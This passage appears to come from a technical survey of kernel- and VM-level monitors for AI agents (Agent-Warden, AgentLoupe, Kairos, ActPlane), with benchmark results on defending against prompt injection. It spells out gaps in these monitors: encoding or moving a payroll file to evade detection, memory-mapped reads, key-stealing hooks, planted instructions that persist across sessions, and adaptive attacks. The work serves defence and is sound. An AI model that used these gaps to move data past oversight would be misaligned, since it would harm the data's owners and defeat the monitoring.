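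### Following salaries.csv through a script

Suppose a monitor has marked salaries.csv, and the agent starts a Python script that copies the file, renames the copy and compresses it.

| What happens | What the monitor does |
|---|---|
| The agent starts the script | Nothing, because the agent has no mark yet |
| The script reads salaries.csv | Marks the script |
| The script writes the contents to /shared/copy.csv | Marks the new file |
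| The script renames the copy to notes.csv | Keeps the mark, because the inode is the same |
| The script starts a compression program | Marks that program |
| The compression program writes notes.zip | Marks the archive |
| The script ends | Marks the agent |

SELinux would by default have given the copy the label of the shared folder, and a content scanner that couldn't unpack the archive would have found nothing in it. The mark survives both steps because the rules depend only on whether a process read marked data before it wrote the file, not on the file's contents.

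The same reasoning applies to summaries. Once the agent's process has read salaries.csv, the monitor marks every file the process writes, however much the model rewords the data. NeuroTaint is weaker here. Cai and colleagues found that repeated rewording could hide the source from it.

### Why innocent files get marked too

Suppose the script also writes a log file containing only the word "done". The monitor marks the log if the script writes it after reading salaries.csv, but not if the script writes it before, because the order of events is the only information the monitor has about how the two files are related.

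When the script ends, the monitor marks the agent and everything the agent writes or starts for the rest of the session. If a backup program reads the log that night, the monitor marks the program and every backup file it writes afterwards. The kernel usually handles a database as one file or a few files, so storing a single salary in it can mark all its other records.

Here, label explosion also affects programs unrelated to the agent. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, used a simulator to test whether better system design can prevent the problem. They varied the number and types of agents and the connections between them. Some designs lost less useful work than others, but none fully prevented the loss, so the researchers concluded that agent systems also need a way to declassify data.

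*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) limits the spread by giving each new prompt its own label. The monitor reads the agent's messages to the model just before encryption and labels each new prompt it recognises with a number. Child processes inherit the label, as do the files and network connections that a labelled process uses. A process also takes on a file's label as soon as it opens the file. When another prompt arrives, AgentLoupe records a link from its new label to the old one.

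AgentLoupe is meant for audit records, where separate labels keep unrelated tasks apart. Using those labels to limit access would be dangerous, because a new label doesn't mean the agent's context has been cleared. If the head of HR asks about salaries and then about holidays, the second prompt gets a new label even though the salary figures are still in the context.

### Tests of Agent-Warden and AgentLoupe

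Both monitors can connect events that appear unrelated in the agent's own logs. In Cui and colleagues' test, the agent started a script that wrote and renamed a file, which an unrelated program later read. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, which covered two versions of the monitor on two types of processor. A standard logging tool for AI applications recorded the agent's part but not what the other program did with the file.

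Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two attacks. In the first, an agent installed a scheduled job, which the operating system later ran outside the agent's process tree. In the second, one session wrote a harmful instruction into a project's standing instructions, and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe traced both attacks back to the prompts that caused them. The second result is useful for protecting files like salaries.csv, because an agent's saved notes can carry data into a new session, where FIDES may lose track of it.

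These tests show that the rules work as designed in a few prepared cases, but not how many harmless files the monitors would mark during a month of office work. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often labels are wrong or missing.

Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. Agent-Warden added 0.2% to 3.5% to running times and AgentLoupe at most 8%. But Agent-Warden doesn't track memory-mapped files, which a program reads as if they were part of its own memory, so a program could read salaries.csv this way without being marked. Agent-Warden also keeps its marks in memory, so they are lost when the computer restarts and can be lost earlier if the kernel runs short of memory. Storing them on disk, as SELinux does with its labels, would solve this but slow the system down.

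Neither monitor blocks anything. A security team could use them to find out that notes.zip had left the company, but only afterwards.

### Kairos: one boundary around the agent

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that can stop an action before it takes effect. The agent, its tools and every program it starts run in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Only three channels lead out of this machine: the project folder, the network, and the terminal where the user gives the task and reads the answer. Kairos runs on the host computer and controls all three.

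Kairos monitors file operations and network requests, which look the same whether they come from a built-in file tool, a shell command or a Python script. It therefore works with an unmodified agent, even one whose code is secret, whereas FIDES and CaMeL need control over the agent's harness.

In Kairos, any file location the agent writes to inherits the combined labels of everything the agent has read before. Kairos uses this broader rule because it can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so it can't follow a mark from process to process. If the agent reads salaries.csv and then writes notes.zip and the one-word log file to the project folder, both files take on the restrictions of salaries.csv. ZTAC, by contrast, lets an agent read back its own files without approval.

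### What the company declares in advance

Kairos gets its first labels from a short policy file. Suppose the HR company runs its agent in a project folder with an hr subfolder and declares the following:

- The user's task and the staff handbook are trusted.
- Everything in hr is sensitive.
- The payroll service may receive HR data.
- A contractor's project website may receive only public data.

Kairos treats everything unlisted as untrusted and public. If a colleague leaves an unlisted copy of salaries.csv in another folder, Kairos treats that copy as public too, which is a risky default for a company with scattered files.

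When the agent tries to change a file or send a request, Kairos makes up to three checks:

1. If an explicit rule forbids the action, Kairos refuses it. A company might forbid deleting the project's version history, for example.
2. It checks the values that steer the action, such as the recipient of a message or the command to run. Each has to come from a trusted source. The body of a message doesn't, because an email summary necessarily contains text from the email.
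3. It checks whether the recipient may receive the data.

The third check requires that

$$\ell(e) \sqsubseteq \mathrm{clr}(\mathrm{obj}(e))$$

Here $\ell(e)$ is the highest sensitivity level of any data that Kairos recognises in the action $e$, $\mathrm{obj}(e)$ is the action's target, and $\mathrm{clr}$ is the target's clearance, the highest level the target may receive. The symbol $\sqsubseteq$ means "is no more sensitive than".

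Kairos releases the action if no rule forbids it and it passes the other two checks. If it fails either of those two checks, Kairos defers it, holding it until a model or a person decides.

Kairos checks outgoing requests for data from sensitive sources instead of assuming that they contain everything the agent has read. It stores the individual words and numbers from those sources and looks for them in each request, ignoring capitalization and spaces. The agent can therefore read salaries.csv and still announce the holiday dates without delay, as long as the announcement contains none of the file's words or numbers. If the file lists an "office manager", though, the word "office" in the announcement would count as a match, and Kairos would hold a harmless message, which is inconvenient but safe.

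### Holding a change until its effects are visible

Some actions look harmless until something else happens. In an example from Hempel and colleagues, an agent follows an online guide to setting up a code project. One step is to install a hook, a script that runs whenever somebody saves a version of the code. Many legitimate projects use such hooks, but this one is designed to steal a private key when it runs.

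A monitor that has to answer at once must either block useful hooks or let the dangerous one through. Kairos can wait:

1. The agent writes the hook. The instruction came from an untrusted web page, so Kairos defers the write.
2. Kairos stores the change in a separate layer above the project folder. The agent sees the hook in place, but the real folder doesn't change.
3. The agent continues and saves a version of the code, which runs the hook.
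4. The hook tries to send the private key to an outside address, and the policy refuses the request.
5. The decision-maker sees this attempt and discards the hook.

Kairos can also hold many network requests. If a request only asks another service to save something, Kairos holds it and gives the agent a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real reply, as when it fetches a web page, someone has to decide whether to allow the request before it goes out.

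Later work may depend on a held change, so Kairos groups the held actions and applies or discards them together. The prototype can keep only one group open at a time. It must apply or discard that group before it holds another uncertain action, and by the end of the task at the latest.

After Kairos discards a change, the agent's context still includes the action that made it, and Kairos can't rewrite the context of an agent it doesn't control. The agent may therefore proceed as if it had installed the hook or sent the message. To correct this, Kairos gives the agent a list of the actions that didn't take effect, with a request to continue with the rest of the task.

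### Who decides

A person or a second language model can make the deferred decisions. Hempel and colleagues used GPT-4.1 in most of their tests. The model receives the user's task, the policy, the held actions, the events that led to them and the untrusted text they depend on. It has no tools, and an unreadable answer counts as a refusal.

Kairos gives the model the source of a value, for instance a bill rather than the user's message. It doesn't call the value "untrusted", because Hempel and colleagues found that a model treats that word as a verdict.

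The decision-maker can release only what the policy has deferred, and it can't reverse a refusal. A company that never wants salary data to leave should write an explicit prohibition, because a model could still approve the transfer if the policy used clearance levels alone.

Each approval in Kairos covers one action and leaves the labels unchanged, much like an approval in APPA. If the agent uses the same untrusted address five times, Kairos may require five approvals. AgentBouncer avoids this by reusing its earlier answers.

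### What Kairos achieved on AgentDojo

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The table compares it with CaMeL and with Progent, which limits tool calls using rules a model derives from the task. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed during an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 82.7 | 59.8 |
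| Progent | 11.5 | 78.2 | 57.6 |
| CaMeL | 0.2 | 38.0 | 40.7 |
| Kairos | 2.7 | 85.1 | 69.5 |

The difference between 85.1% and 82.7% is only a few tasks in a single run, so it probably doesn't mean that Kairos makes an agent more capable. It does suggest that the protection interferes little with useful work on these tasks. The gain during attacks is larger, plausibly because an undefended agent that follows a planted instruction often abandons the user's task, whereas Kairos reminds the agent to continue.

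Hempel and colleagues also tested a strict version that refused every action Kairos would otherwise defer. When there was no attack, the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks, half as many as with the full system. The share of successful attacks stayed about the same, so on this benchmark the second model let the agent complete more tasks without a measurable loss of security.

The ranking multiplies the share of tasks completed when there is no attack by the share of attacks stopped. Kairos scores 82.8 and CaMeL 37.9. The percentages for each setting correspond to 14 successful attacks out of 629 with Kairos and one with CaMeL. A company that guards payroll data might prefer a different measure, because one leaked file could do more harm than many unfinished tasks. CaMeL's low completion rate also depends on the test conditions, since its developers reported a much higher one.

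Two harder benchmarks show where deferral causes problems:

- On AgentDyn, only 1.7% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 37.1% of tasks during attacks, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent. Tasks that had to continue past one held action kept 90% of their usual success rate, and those that had to continue past two or more kept 62%.
- In AutoDojo, an attacker rewrites each planted instruction over six rounds to get past the defence. With Kairos, 8.8% of these attacks succeeded. They worked on tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the second model took the attacker's text in that document as the user's wish.

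Deferral seems to put a manageable load on the model that decides. On AgentDojo tasks without an attack, the policy released 83% of actions by itself, and the extra model calls increased token use by 17.7%. The virtual machine adds about 2 milliseconds to each file operation and just over 1 millisecond to each network request.

None of the three benchmarks tested the virtual machine, because their tools exist only in simulation. Hempel and colleagues connected Kairos to the benchmarks through an adapter that also gave it each tool's name and arguments. In real use, Kairos would receive only file operations and requests. It would probably have to defer more of them, since it would have less information about what each one was for.

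### When the agent disguises what it read

Kairos can recognise salary data in a request only if the data still looks the same. Hempel and colleagues therefore assume that an agent may obey an attacker completely but won't deliberately change values to hide their origin.

Suppose the head of HR asks the agent to update the project plan on the contractor's website. She names the site herself, so its address is trusted. The table below shows how the published rules would apply to salaries.csv.

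| What the agent does | What Kairos would do |
|---|---|
| Reads the file and pastes three rows into the update | Recognise the figures and defer the request |
| Copies the file to the notes folder, then reads the copy | Treat the copy as sensitive |
| Moves the file to the notes folder, then reads it | Treat the contents as public |
| Encodes three rows inside the virtual machine and sends them | Find no match and release the request |
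| Sends the total cost of a 3% raise | Probably find no match and release the request |

Kairos detects a copy because the agent has to read the original to make it. It misses a move because moving a file requires no read and the sensitivity label belongs to the old location. The company could prevent this with a rule against moving anything out of hr, as ZTAC restricts renaming. SELinux has the opposite pattern, tracking moved files but not copies.

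Encoding is harder to deal with because Kairos no longer recognises a value once the agent has altered it. If the value is a trusted address, Kairos defers the request, which is a safe mistake, but if it is a salary, Kairos lets the data out.

The assumption fits poorly with the attacker that Hempel and colleagues describe, who knows how Kairos works and what the policy contains. That attacker could add an instruction to encode the data. The case in the last row of the table can occur without an attacker, because calculating a total is ordinary office work.

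More comparisons would help a little. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, describe a system that checks each tool call for protected values in a fixed set of encodings, but they acknowledge that it misses data the agent has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces.

Kairos could instead attach the labels of everything the agent has read to every later action. This would cover disguised values, but Hempel and colleagues expect that Kairos would then defer almost every action after the agent reads its first untrusted document.

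AgentDojo provides little evidence on this problem. Most of Kairos's measured protection comes from the second check, because a planted instruction usually includes a recipient or web address that appears in no trusted source. An attack that sends disguised salary data to a permitted address would test a different part of the system.

### The guarantee that remains

If an agent does disguise data, Kairos still guarantees what Hempel and colleagues call confinement:

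- Every action that leaves the virtual machine passes through the monitor.
- No action becomes permanent before the monitor releases it.
- If the monitor refuses an action, it never takes effect outside.

This holds even for a fully hostile agent if the virtual machine has no other way out and the host computer and the monitor work correctly. Even then, the monitor may still release the wrong actions. For example, an encoded salary table can go through every step properly and still reach the contractor.

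A company can confine the agent without relying on Kairos to recognise data. It could run payroll tasks in a separate virtual machine that blocks all network requests to outside services. These requests would fail however the agent encoded the salaries. The agent could not update the contractor's website from that machine, but a task that uses the payroll file rarely needs to.

Kairos makes an exception for the company that runs the language model. It logs traffic to that company but always releases it, because the agent can't work without the model. Kairos is therefore no better suited than AgentBouncer to protecting Roy's solver code, which he wants to keep out of the model's context. Running the model inside the virtual machine would remove the exception.

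### ActPlane: rules that follow data inside the kernel

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses labels like Agent-Warden's and can also block actions. The system, which Roy considered for his compiler problem, runs in the Linux kernel and labels processes, files and network addresses. Like Agent-Warden, it passes labels on when a process starts another process or reads or writes a file.

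A company could label everything in /hr and forbid any process with that label to connect to an outside address. If the agent's script reads salaries.csv and tries to send the figures out, ActPlane blocks the connection even if the script has compressed or encoded them, because the rule depends on what the script has read, not on what it sends. The rule would also block the agent's own process if it read the file, so it would have to exempt the model provider's address.

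ActPlane can also require events to happen in a certain order. One of its rules lets an agent save a version of the code only if the tests have passed since the last edit. To apply this rule, ActPlane has to keep a record of when the code last changed and whether the tests have passed since.

### What 64 projects ask of their agents

Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files for agents in 64 popular code repositories to find out how many rules need this kind of memory. A language model divided the files into 2,116 statements and classified them, and people checked a sample of 100. About 64% of the statements told the agent what to do or avoid, and the rest described the project.

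| What a monitor would need to observe | Share of the 1,361 rules | Example | Can ActPlane enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing the system can see | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes | No |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer one way of declaring variables | No |
| A single event | 29% | Never publish directly to the main branch | Yes |
| Several events | 16% | Run all the tests before saving a version | Yes |

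A system could in principle observe violations of 83% of the rules, but ActPlane covers only the last two groups, which make up 45%. A minority of the rules need memory across events, yet 81% of the repositories contain at least one such rule.

Only 26% of the observable rules contain everything a monitor needs to enforce them. For example, a monitor can't enforce "run all the tests" until somebody specifies which command runs them. Zheng and colleagues therefore have an agent turn the instructions into exact rules. GPT-5.5 produced usable code for all 607 rules in the last two groups at under 3 cents per rule, though code that compiles can still misstate a rule.

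Most of these rules are about good programming, not secrets. The study is good evidence that fixed lists of paths and commands can't express what developers want from the agents on their projects. It doesn't show how often an office needs to track payroll data across programs.

### Rules the agent can't remove

An agent that writes its own rules could also write weak ones. ActPlane prevents it from weakening anyone else's by arranging the rules in levels. The company loads its rules before the agent starts, and every process the agent starts inherits them:

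$$\text{rules}(D) = \text{rules}(\text{parent}(D)) + \text{local}(D)$$

Here $D$ is a group of processes, such as a helper agent and everything it runs. The helper can add restrictions but can't remove inherited ones. The kernel also rejects an added rule that would trigger an exception in an inherited rule. If an attacker takes over the agent, the agent's own rules may become useless, but the company's rule about /hr still applies.

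Labels are similarly hard to remove. Whoever wrote a rule can clear its labels, but the agent can't clear labels from the company's rules. This protects salaries.csv, but it also lets labels accumulate on harmless processes and files during a long session.

### How well ActPlane works

Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark with 361 tasks that tell an agent to do something harmful, such as sending out passwords or altering financial records. Without protection, the agent behaved unsafely on 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of these cases (74%) before the harm was complete.

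GPT-5.5 wrote the rules for each task after reading the task description, which openly asked for the harmful action. In this respect the test was easier than a real attack, where the instruction may be hidden in a file that the agent opens after the model has written the rules. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

A second test measured whether ActPlane detects forbidden actions that the agent performs indirectly. It used 38 rules from the repositories and 190 recorded sequences of actions, 114 of which broke a rule. Some broke it directly, and others did so inside a script or a harmless-looking build file. ActPlane detected 77% of the violations. FIDES and two simpler tool-level monitors detected between 34% and 40%, and almost none of those in build files.

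When ActPlane detects a violation, it tells the agent which rule it broke and how to comply. In tests, the agent then corrected itself in nearly all the detected cases. When the researchers replaced this message with an ordinary "permission denied", detection hardly changed, but the agent corrected itself in less than a third of the cases.

ActPlane also interfered with 18 of the 76 permitted sequences, mostly because a rule was too broad. The missed violations often came from rules that were too narrow. After the model saw what had gone wrong and revised the rules once, ActPlane caught 26 of the 28 violations that had gone uncorrected, so better rules would help more than a better monitor.

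With 32 rules, ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of a recorded agent session and 6.5% to that of a demanding software build. With 100 rules, the increase stayed below 8.4%.

### What ActPlane cannot see

ActPlane missed 28 harmful cases on OpenAgentSafety. In some, the harm was in a chat message. In others, the agent wrote harmful text into a file it was allowed to change. In the rest, the agent altered data inside another service, such as a database or an online file store, where ActPlane could not observe the individual operation.

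ActPlane doesn't inspect file contents, so it depends entirely on files being labeled correctly at the start. A payroll file stored outside /hr gets no HR label, and neither does anything the agent makes from it. The label is also missing from data copied before ActPlane started, such as three rows that a colleague pasted into the project plan last month.
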